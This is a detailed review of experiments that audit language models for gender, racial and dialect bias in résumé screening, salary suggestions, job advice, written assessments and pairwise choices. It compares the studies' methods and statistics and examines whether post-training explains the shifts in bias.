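In simple screening tasks, models released since 2024 have seldom favoured White or male names, but some results from this period differ. Keita and colleagues cite Nghiem and colleagues (2024), who found that models preferred White female-sounding names, and Salinas and colleagues (2024), who found that models gave less favourable advice when a name suggested a woman or a member of a minority.

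### The same 2023 model in other experiments

To show a reversal, Gao and colleagues also need evidence that an earlier generation of models leaned the other way, and GPT-3.5 is their only model from that generation. Several other groups tested GPT-3.5 too.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had a language model score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and, like Bertrand and Mullainathan, assigned the names at random. Each résumé had only one name, so this wasn't a matched-résumé experiment in the strict sense.

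Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. With men and women combined, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below White candidates, because Black women's lead of about 0.16 points over White women partly offset the gap between Black and White men.

Such differences are small on a 100-point scale but matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Compared with similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The racial callback gap (White minus Black) would thus be +1.4 points among men and −0.3 among women.

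The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women. It attributes the penalty against Black men to "most models" in one passage and to all five in another.

These results also reveal a limitation in Gao and colleagues' analysis. They combined male and female pairs when they calculated the race gap, so a model that favoured Black women strongly and penalised Black men slightly would appear simply to favour Black candidates. Their gender experiment covered all four combinations of race and gender, so they could have reported the race gap separately for men and women.

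Gaebler and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-3.5, on matched versions of real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones. In the study's plots, the differences were at most roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in the ratings, and the racial differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral.

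Gaebler and colleagues then changed the set-up for GPT-3.5 to see whether the pattern would disappear. They reworded the prompt four times, dropped the written summary, removed the interview transcripts and added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils. Women and minority candidates still received somewhat higher ratings.

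In 2024, Wang and colleagues published JobFair, a benchmark that used real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction to test ten models for gender bias. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, seven of the ten showed a significant bias against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three.

| Experiment | What GPT-3.5 judged | Form of the answer | Gender favoured | Race favoured |
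|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | short profiles for 6,006 postings | yes or no | men | White |
| An and colleagues | random résumés for 20 entry-level jobs | score from 0 to 100 | women | White among men, Black among women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | real teaching applications | rating from 1 to 5 | women | Black, Hispanic and Asian |
| JobFair | real résumés in three industries | score | women | not tested |

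Three of the four experiments found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while the fourth, by Gao and colleagues, found that it favoured men. The race results are more mixed, and only Gao and colleagues found a consistent preference for White names. Two further audits reached different results even though they tested the same June 2023 version of the model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* reports that one found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

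### What could explain the conflict

Different versions of GPT-3.5 may account for part of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023 but give no version number. If they used a later version with the same name, the label "2023 model" would also be wrong.

The missing job advertisement is a less likely cause. An and colleagues' main prompt named only the job title, but their results held when they added a full advertisement. The choice of teaching jobs cannot be the whole explanation either, because An and colleagues found higher scores for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

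The form of the answer is a more likely explanation. Bias can affect any applicant's score, but it changes a yes-or-no decision only for applicants near the cut-off. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of Gao and colleagues' candidates, so its cut-off lay among the weakest profiles, whereas An and colleagues' cut-off of 80 accepted only about the top third. A model could favour women among strong applicants and men among weak ones. A simple test would be to ask GPT-3.5 for both a score and a decision on the same profiles, then compare the gender gaps at several cut-offs.

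Differences in acceptance rate also complicate the comparison between model generations in Gao and colleagues' table. The later models accepted between 13% and 78% of candidates, so the applicants near their cutoffs were stronger than those near GPT-3.5's. Stricter selection could therefore explain part of the apparent change between generations.

*Minimal But Conditional*, a 2026 audit of commercial and open-weight models, offers a more general explanation for the conflicting evidence, which is that studies tend to test a single condition and rarely confirm that their instrument can detect bias. Gao and colleagues' method can detect it, since it found large gaps for other models even though it found no clear gap for GPT-5.4-mini, but they used only one prompt throughout.

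### Whether post-training caused a reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first pushed models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as the methods matured. The OpenAI models follow this path, with race gaps of +2.12 for GPT-3.5, −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini. That is only one model per stage, though, and other researchers failed to reproduce the GPT-3.5 result. GPT-5.4-mini can reason at length before it answers, but Gao and colleagues switched this reasoning off and required a single word, so its result may not hold for an employer who leaves reasoning on.

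Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also hypothesise that post-training caused the gaps they found, though they say the source is unclear. Törnberg argues that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, a lower hiring score for a Black name, and left other biases alone. In the same experiment, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6.0 points across all 19. This fits Törnberg's explanation well, because a general shift in favour of Black people should have raised both the hiring scores and the self-discipline ratings.

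However, none of these experiments tested the explanation, which would require running the same matched résumés through a model before and after post-training. Comparing finished models from different years cannot isolate the cause, because training text, model size and post-training all changed together. Size alone might matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap in the panel and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

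Gao and colleagues also argue that race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, which would point to a common mechanism. In their published figures, the correlation is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5. Among the later models, a stronger preference for Black names doesn't go with a stronger preference for women. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap but a modest gender gap, and Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap but no clear race gap. If post-training is responsible, it seems to have affected race and gender separately.

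The newest model in these experiments is GLM-5.1, from April 2026. Keita and colleagues published their study in November 2026 but tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. The results therefore shouldn't be taken to describe models released in the second half of 2026.

### Evidence from Japan and the Netherlands

If the preference for women comes from post-training in English, it might weaken in another language or in a labour market with different norms. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested this in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They took 60 résumés from JobFair and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They then paired each résumé with twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models, working entirely in Japanese, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for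 jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse.

Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.20. Since the scores are whole numbers, the gap is equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference for women relative to the spread of its scores, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3's preference was weaker, and Llama 3.3 70B's wasn't statistically significant. The effect appeared for all four jobs, including finance manager and doctor. Women also scored higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit", despite the country's male-dominated management.

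The models still favoured women when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The average difference fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change well within chance. Removing the names eliminated the effect because the two versions were otherwise identical. Real applications often contain other clues to gender. Gaebler and colleagues found that software could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after they had removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges.

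The Japanese study is persuasive about the direction of the bias in these models, but less persuasive about Japanese hiring, because the résumés describe American careers and a model wrote the Japanese text. The headline estimate also uses only 2,976 pairs, although 60 résumés, two jobs each, twelve name pairs and five models should give 7,200. Hoffstedde and colleagues don't explain the difference.

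The Dutch evidence is harder to compare. Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, tested four models for bias by gender and country of origin, signalling the group either with a first name or by stating it outright. All four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed some bias and were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

*Dutch LLM Overview*, a guide to models for Dutch public bodies, publishes scores from a hiring benchmark that the Ministry of Internal Affairs helped to develop. In a typical item, the model decides whether to hire a person "with extensive experience" who is interviewing for a job as a data scientist. Each score is the largest difference in hiring rates between any two groups, so it doesn't show which group the model favoured.

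On the Dutch benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B has a difference of 0% for both nationality and gender, although it had the largest race gap in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-8B has differences of 10% for nationality and 7% for gender, while a much larger and newer Qwen model in their experiment had gaps of about 1 point or less. The Dutch benchmark uses other groups and another language, which may explain some of the mismatch. Its items are also very short, and a model that hires everyone with "extensive experience" would score 0% however it treated borderline candidates. An employer couldn't safely use the result of one test to predict the result of the other.

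### Whether a gap can compensate for bias elsewhere

Most of the gaps in later models favour groups that human employers have discriminated against, and people disagree about whether this is a fault. Gao and colleagues think it is, writing that a screener which favours either side "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment regardless of race or gender". US law on disparate treatment also protects White and male applicants. The strongest argument for this view is that losing an interview because of a name does a person the same harm whichever group the name suggests.

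Hiring involves several decisions, so a model's bias at one stage could act as a counterweight to human bias at another. If human employers favour White candidates, a model that treats candidates equally leaves that bias in place, while one that leans the other way could offset it. An and colleagues come close to this position when they write that GPT "has the potential to mitigate the gender bias", though they call for the remaining biases to be minimised. A defender of the counterweight could add that identical résumés may not reflect identical ability, because if earlier employers discriminated, a Black applicant may have had to be better than a White one to get the same jobs.

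In Kline and colleagues' field experiment, the callback rate for White names was 1.09 times the rate for Black names. If employers showed the same relative preference among applicants a model had already screened, the model would have to accept Black candidates at 1.09 times the White rate to cancel it, for example 52.2% against 47.8%. None of the models Gao and colleagues tested reached that ratio. Llama-3.1-8B came closest, at about 1.07, while GPT-4o-mini's preference for Black candidates would offset only about a seventh of the employers' preference.

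For gender, the argument is weaker at this stage of hiring. The same field experiment found almost identical callback rates for men and women overall, so a model that favours women would create an average gap where there was almost none. It might help women at firms that favour men, but it would further disadvantage men at firms that favour women. A uniform preference has a similar drawback for race, because a preference large enough to offset the bias of the firms that discriminate most would be far too large at other firms.

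The benefit may also miss many of the people it would be meant to help. An and colleagues found that Black men were disadvantaged even though Black women gained. Törnberg's models favoured Black names, but they were much less likely to rate people as hireable when their introductions were in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, than when the same content was in standard American English. All 19 models showed this difference, which averaged 30.5 points, about ten times the advantage from a Black name. Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect itself justifies rating its speakers as less educated, though an employer might defend part of the penalty for a job that involves formal writing.

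Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that systems using embeddings to select résumés favoured White names over Black ones in 85.1% of its tests. If an employer uses such a system to draw up a shortlist and a language model to score it, Black applicants who don't make the shortlist can't benefit from the language model's more favourable scores.

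## Matched experiments on ranking, pay, job advice and written assessments

Employers ask language models whether to interview a candidate, but a model may also draw up a shortlist, propose a salary, suggest suitable jobs or write the note that a recruiter reads about a candidate. The same model can favour different groups on different tasks, even when the candidates are the same.

### Shortlists based on embeddings

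*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) describes the embedding experiment that Brookings later summarised. The system selects the résumés whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of the job description, without generating any text. The name is part of the résumé's text, so changing it slightly changes the embedding and can affect whether the résumé is selected.

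The three models are all based on Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model from 2023. Their developers trained them further on pairs of texts to move the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 public résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and selected the most similar 10% for each description. Résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.044 higher in cosine similarity than résumés from other occupations, so even a tiny shift caused by a name can change which résumés are selected.

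Each pair of groups was compared in 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, to see whether the system selected the two groups at different rates. Male names had a significant advantage in 14 tests and female names in 3. Black men did worst, as White men's names had an advantage over theirs in all 27 tests. Black women's names had an advantage over Black men's in 18 tests, and the reverse was true in 4. According to Brookings, the systems selected Black men's names "0% of the time" when compared with White men's, but this figure is the share of tests that favoured Black men over White men. The systems may still have selected some Black men's names in those tests.

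A smaller problem is that the overall race percentages don't fit the stated number of tests. Wilson and Caliskan report that White names had the advantage in 85.1% of 27 tests and Black names in 8.6%, but two tests out of 27 would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. The published percentages fit a total of 81 tests, so they may combine three different cut-offs.

The racial result depends on which names stand for each group. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to mirror the relative size of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 14 tests and White names in 6. This suggests that the cause is not simply an association with race, and that the models may have responded largely to how familiar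 a name was. Black applicants could still be disadvantaged in practice, because the main set of names is closer to what an employer would see in a real applicant pool. However, name frequency can't explain why Black men did worse than Black women, since the two groups' names were about equally common.

These models were among the best open-weight models for document retrieval in April 2024, so the numbers don't describe current embedding systems.

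Chatbots can also rank candidates directly. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 Bloomberg investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which Black women ranked first for software engineering jobs in only 11% of tests, while Hispanic women were twice as likely as men to rank first for human resources jobs. In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 gave Black women the highest scores of any group, so one model's scores and rankings can favour different groups. The occupations and résumés also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the form of the output alone.

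### Women hired more often, men offered more

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking different questions about the same candidates. They took 120 real, anonymised résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and combined each with 25 popular male names and 25 popular female names. In a second version, they used 25 gender-neutral names followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". They asked each model, in the role of a hiring manager, to rate how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire the person, and set the total annual pay to offer. They sent each question in a separate request, so the pay offer couldn't be a reaction to the hiring decision.

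Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job, and the models rated women as more qualified in almost all the results. Yet GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 offered women less money. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The paper appeared in 2026 but grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, and all the models are several generations old.

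The introduction to Gerszberg and colleagues' paper mentions women being offered around 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. This was the most extreme of many results, and it rests on five résumés. It came from Mistral 7B, for consulting jobs, with stated pronouns and an added fairness instruction. When the researchers combined all the fields, the gap shrank to less than 3 cents.

They also tried two changes to the prompt that might reduce bias. One told the model to give a reason for its answer. The other added a sentence that cited the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion and required the model to evaluate everyone "in a fair and unbiased way". Neither change reduced bias consistently, alone or combined. Asking for a reason also lowered the chance of being hired by 15% with gendered names and 26% with pronouns. When the prompt already contained the fairness sentence,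 asking for a reason lowered it by 40% and 34% respectively.

For GPT-3.5, the fairness sentence made the gender difference in hiring larger. With the original prompt and gendered names, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no effect) was 0.012. With the fairness sentence and the same number of candidates, it fell to about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

The prompts' failure is less clear in some of the other results because of how Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias. Their score for a pair of groups is essentially 1 minus the p-value, so with thousands of answers, any clear gap gives a score of almost exactly 1. If a prompt changed the p-value from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, the gap would have shrunk considerably, but the score would hardly have moved. Comparing the gaps themselves, in percentage points or dollars, would show whether the prompts partly reduced them.

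Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, had already found the same split between hiring and pay. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B eight first names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked each model to pick the best candidate for a job. They told the models only that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose white female names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

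For the pay experiment, Nghiem and colleagues rewrote 560 biographies in gender-neutral language, attached 320 different first names to them and asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to recommend a salary. In nearly all the occupations with a significant gap, both recommended less for female names. The exceptions were rapper for both, and DJ and model (the occupation) for Llama 3. The gaps averaged 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3, and reached 5% between some combinations of race and gender. Without a biography, GPT-3.5 had a significant gender gap in only four of 28 occupations, and in three of them (attorney, physician and DJ) it recommended more for women. The direction of a pay gap can therefore also depend on how much information the prompt gives about the candidate.

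Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question looks likely to expose bias. A yes-or-no hiring question about a woman resembles a familiar test of discrimination, while a request for a salary figure looks more like a calculation. This explanation would fit the results, but neither experiment tested it.

### One career, twelve applicants

In a November 2026 experiment, Keita and colleagues compared several outputs for the same candidates. They started with 2,484 public résumés from 24 occupational categories and made twelve versions of each, covering two genders and six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and title (such as "Mrs."), the pronouns, a few words about memberships and languages, and some descriptions typical of writing about men or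 women. For example, two versions of one résumé described Mrs. Emily Walker as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and Mr. Ryan Allen as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

Five models read every version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The prompt for the regular recruiter described someone with 4 to 10 years of experience who often relied on intuition under time pressure and had no formal training in avoiding bias. The senior expert had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardised methods and had received ethics or fairness training. In each role, the models estimated a salary three times under different instructions, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The full design required 1,490,400 requests.

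When the models considered the entire profile, the male version received the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, and within each of the six groups. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average female salary, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It remained positive under 48 different analyses, including some that removed very high salaries or trimmed extreme values. For comparison, Keita and colleagues note that the EU's pay transparency rules require employers to investigate unexplained gender gaps of 5% or more, though that threshold applies to real wages.

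All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

Telling the models to estimate the salary from the name only, while still showing them the whole résumé, increased the gap in eight of the ten combinations. For Mistral 7B acting as the regular recruiter, the gap grew from $2,088 to $4,846. Keita and colleagues treat this as a stress test because the instruction tells the model to use the name. An employer is unlikely to write such a prompt.

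The senior role, which described the reader as trained in fairness, did not reliably reduce the gap either. Across five models and three instructions, it narrowed the gap significantly in seven of fifteen cases and widened it in two. When the models considered the entire profile, the only significant change was a $321 reduction for GPT-3.5. The role was about as unreliable as the prompts that Gerszberg and colleagues tried.

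Racial differences in salary varied much more between models. For the regular recruiter, 19 of the 30 comparisons between groups were significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama-3.1-8B. The salary differences are also hard to interpret. For instance, the text for Black candidates mentioned the National Society of Black Engineers, which a model might read as a professional qualification. In a separate check, models usually identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates as intended, but for the White versions they mostly answered that they couldn't tell, and identified only 8% as White.

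### How much of the pay gap comes from the name

The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, so the main reported gap isn't caused purely by an identity cue. A model might reasonably propose a higher salary for a "senior manager" than for a "team lead", whoever the candidate is. To address this, Keita and colleagues ran a further experiment on 300 of the résumés, using White and Black candidates and four of the models.

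They added two crossed versions of each résumé. In the invented pair above, these would present Ryan Allen as an "understanding" people manager and Emily Walker as a "technical" lead. If S(M, f) is the salary for a male name with female-typical descriptions, and the other combinations follow the same pattern, the two effects are

name effect = ½ [S(M, m) − S(F, m) + S(M, f) − S(F, f)]

description effect = ½ [S(M, m) − S(M, f) + S(F, m) − S(F, f)]

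Adding the name and description effects gives S(M, m) − S(F, f), the difference between the original male and female versions. The name effect includes the title and pronouns, because these always changed with the name. For DeepSeek-V3 as the regular recruiter, the name added 1.47% and the descriptions 1.03%, so the name accounted for 59% of the total gap of 2.50%.

The table gives the results as percentages of the average female salary. Positive numbers favour men, and an asterisk marks an effect that Keita and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. The gaps in the full experiment differ from the sums of the two effects because the smaller experiment used fewer résumés and only two racial groups.

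| Model | Role | Gap in the full experiment | Effect of name, title and pronouns | Effect of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | regular | 1.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | senior | 1.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | regular | 1.2% | −0.41%* | 1.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini | senior | 1.0% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | regular | 2.3% | 1.47% | 1.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | senior | 2.0% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
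| Llama-3.1-8B | regular | 2.2% | 1.33% | 2.34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | senior | 2.8% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral 7B | regular | 2.1% | 1.19% | 2.48% |
| Mistral 7B | senior | 2.6% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

Male-typical descriptions raised the salary in all eight cases. The name had a detectable effect in four. It accounted for 32% of the gap for Mistral 7B, 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and 59% for DeepSeek-V3 as regular recruiters, and 54% for Llama-3.1-8B as the senior expert. Keita and colleagues summarise this as roughly a third to three fifths, but that range leaves out the cases in which the name seemed to matter little. Averaged over all eight cases, the name effect is about 0.8% and the total about 2.6%, so the name accounted for around 30% of the gap and the descriptions for around 70%.

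Llama-3.1-8B is the best example of a model favouring different groups in different tasks. In the callback experiment by Gao and colleagues, where only the names differed, it slightly favoured women. In the pay experiment, a male name, title and pronouns raised its salary estimate by 1.3% or 2.0% even when the descriptions were the same. GPT-4o-mini also favoured women for callbacks, but its pay gap came from the descriptions, and the name had no clear effect on its salary estimates.

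Models seem to reproduce the gender pay gap when they set pay as well as when they predict it. Keita and colleagues told the models to "predict" a salary. Women in the United States earn less than men on average, so a lower prediction for Emily Walker than for Ryan Allen may simply be an accurate forecast. The forecast becomes discriminatory when an employer uses it to decide what to offer. In the earlier experiments, Gerszberg and colleagues asked what the model would offer, and Nghiem and colleagues asked what it would recommend. In both cases, most models still gave women less.

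None of these pay experiments includes a model released after 2024. In Gao and colleagues' callback experiment, the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gender gap, but an employer can't infer a model's salary suggestions from its interview decisions, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B show. For race, Törnberg's contrasting results for hireability and self-discipline suggest that differences in later models' judgements still depend on what the models are asked to judge.

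### Which jobs models suggest to whom

In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), Salinas, Shah and colleagues tested job advice with prompts about a friend who had just lost a job in the United States and might have to return to another country. They varied the country and the friend's pronouns, and asked GPT-3.5 and the first LLaMA model for job suggestions and typical salaries 50 times for each combination.

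Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often to men. In two of the three prompts, GPT-3.5 was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse or labouring work to a man. But the salaries it gave for the suggested jobs were almost the same for men and women. This doesn't contradict the pay experiments, because Salinas and colleagues asked what the suggested jobs pay on average, not what a particular man or woman should earn.

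Nationality had a larger effect. In two of the three prompts, GPT-3.5 suggested software and engineering jobs in fewer than 15% of its answers for Mexico and more than 90% for every other country. The median salary for its suggestions was about $30,000 for Mexicans and between $85,000 and $106,000 for everyone else. Salinas and colleagues link this to a history of discrimination against Mexican Americans.

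The paper's comparison prompts complicate this explanation. When the prompt mentioned no country, the median salary was also low, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. The unusual result may therefore be the high salaries for the other nationalities. A sentence about someone who must leave the country if they have no job could suggest a skilled worker on an employer-sponsored visa, and GPT-3.5 may have made that assumption for Germans and Indians but not for Mexicans. This would still be a stereotype about Mexicans, but about whether they are skilled migrants rather than whether they deserve well-paid jobs.

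In a 2024 experiment, Nghiem and colleagues compared the names that language models picked for 30 occupations with US employment data. GPT-3.5 chose women more often than men in 14 of the 15 mostly female occupations and in 9 of the 15 mostly male ones. This shows both a general preference for women and a stereotype about which jobs they do. Black names were rarely the most frequent choice, but GPT-3.5 picked them disproportionately for the job of rapper.

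When models see a full résumé, gender seems to have less influence on the jobs they suggest. Keita and colleagues compared the top five suggestions for the male and female versions of each résumé by dividing the number of shared titles by the number of distinct titles across both lists. Two lists with two titles in common would score 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The average scores ranged from 0.13 for Mistral 7B to 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's lists may differ mainly because its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. In a small check on eight résumés, its lists scored 0.52 when it received the same prompt twice and 0.53 when the gender changed.

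In all ten combinations of model and role, the models put a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, although two of these differences weren't significant. The descriptions of men included phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", so gender may not be the cause.

The way a person writes can affect the jobs a model suggests, even when no name is given. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English without mentioning race. According to Keita and colleagues, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for the African American English text. They also cite the study as evidence that training on human preferences can hide bias at the surface. Törnberg's experiment showed that later models still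 penalise the dialect, which a company would miss if it tested its system only by swapping names.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six open-weight models play job seekers of different races and genders and rate their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. For advertisements with subtly exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers, at about 6.8 for both men and women. Within each racial group, ratings for men and women differed by at most 0.16 points. If a job site used such ratings to decide which advertisements to show, it might steer Black users away from some employers before they could apply.

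### What models write about candidates

A written assessment can influence a recruiter even if the model makes no decision. Keita and colleagues counted the adjectives in the models' recommendations and sorted them with a dictionary that psychologists use to study stereotypes. In every combination of model and role, the share of "warmth" adjectives (friendliness and morality) was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher for the female versions, and the share of "agency" adjectives (assertiveness) was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher for the male versions.

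Most of this difference came from the résumés, which already called women "caring" and men "decisive". When Keita and colleagues removed such words from both recommendations in a pair, the differences became much smaller and often disappeared. The experiment with crossed versions also suggests this, because the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect on warmth or agency in only one of 16 tests, and in that one the male name reduced the share of agentic adjectives. The résumés do not explain some remaining warmth for women in recommendations by DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B.

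So these models mostly repeated gendered language instead of adding their own, but repeating it can still do harm. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that human referees describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones, and a study by Wan and colleagues (2023) that found gendered language in reference letters written by language models. If a model uses such a letter to propose a salary, the wording could lower a woman's pay even after the employer has removed her name. No experiment here followed a letter through that whole process, but the pay results show that gendered wording can lower the salary a model proposes.

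Models can also introduce bias when they make up details about a candidate. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) had GPT models score existing résumés and write new ones for people with different names, and found biases that followed stereotypes, according to Keita and colleagues. As with the invented profiles in Bai and colleagues' decision tasks, bias in generated résumés matters more to a job seeker who asks a chatbot to draft one than to an employer who already has finished résumés.

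In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied résumé summaries on a much larger scale. GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés, each paired with eight names that signalled different races and genders. Every summary had three factual sentences and a one-sentence assessment of the candidate's fit for the job. The models had to refer to every candidate as "they", and almost none of the summaries revealed the name.

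The factual sentences, the length and the average tone hardly changed with the name. The evaluative sentence usually stayed similar too, but occasionally changed a good deal, especially in the open-weight models. For one chief executive post, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that a candidate with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, the model listed work the candidate had done, including "staff management". An automatic classifier scored the sentences at 0.08 and 0.90 for agency, on a scale from 0 to 1. A human reader might see a much smaller difference, but Nghiem and colleagues didn't ask recruiters to judge the texts.

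As a check on whether other models would react to the wording, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma scored candidates from 1 to 10 based on the full résumé, the whole summary or the evaluative sentence alone. With a pass mark of 6, the share of discordant pairs was as follows.

| Scoring model | Full résumé | Whole summary | Evaluative sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 4.4% | 10.2% |

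Some racial groups consistently did better than others when the models scored the full résumés. This pattern largely disappeared when the models saw only the evaluative sentence, but more matched pairs received different decisions. Average scores would hide these differences because no group had a clear advantage. The whole summary was a safer basis for a decision than the evaluative sentence, and for GPT-4o-mini it was slightly more stable than the résumé.

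The names weren't the main source of this instability. Nghiem and colleagues also generated each summary twice with the same name, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance variation in a model's output. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name shifted the evaluative sentence unusually far, repeating the request with the same name did so too. An employer could therefore find most of the fragile assessments by running each request twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender, and send them to a human reviewer.

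## How order, wording and weak judgement affect the measured gap

Matched-résumé experiments attribute any difference in a model's responses to two versions of an application to the identity cue that changed. But language models also change their answers because of candidate order, a line break or chance, and they sometimes fail to pick the better candidate. These weaknesses can create an apparent gap, hide a real one or change its size.

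### Choosing between two CVs

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) asked 22 models to choose the more qualified of two candidates. The models saw a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a male first name and one with a female first name. The experiment covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so each CV carried both a male and a female name, and each gender came first once.

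The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and the candidate listed first in 63.5%. All 22 models significantly favoured women. Twenty-one also significantly favoured the first candidate, while a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the second.

If the woman had always come first, these two preferences would have been impossible to tell apart. The table shows two invented models that would both choose the woman 65% of the time when she comes first, but would choose her at different rates when she comes second.

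| Model | Woman chosen when listed first | Woman chosen when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that favours the first candidate | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Invented model that favours women | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Rozado's 22 models combined | about 70% | about 43% | 57% |

The last row follows from Rozado's two overall percentages. If f is the share of women chosen when listed first and s the share chosen when listed second, then

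(f + s) / 2 = 0.569 and (f + 1 − s) / 2 = 0.635

which gives f = 0.70 and s = 0.43. So despite the overall preference for women, a man listed first still beat a woman about 57% of the time.

Other details irrelevant to merit also influenced the models' choices. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. This apparent slight preference for men disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between men and women. Adding "he/him" or "she/her" after a candidate's name raised that candidate's share of the choices to 53.0%.

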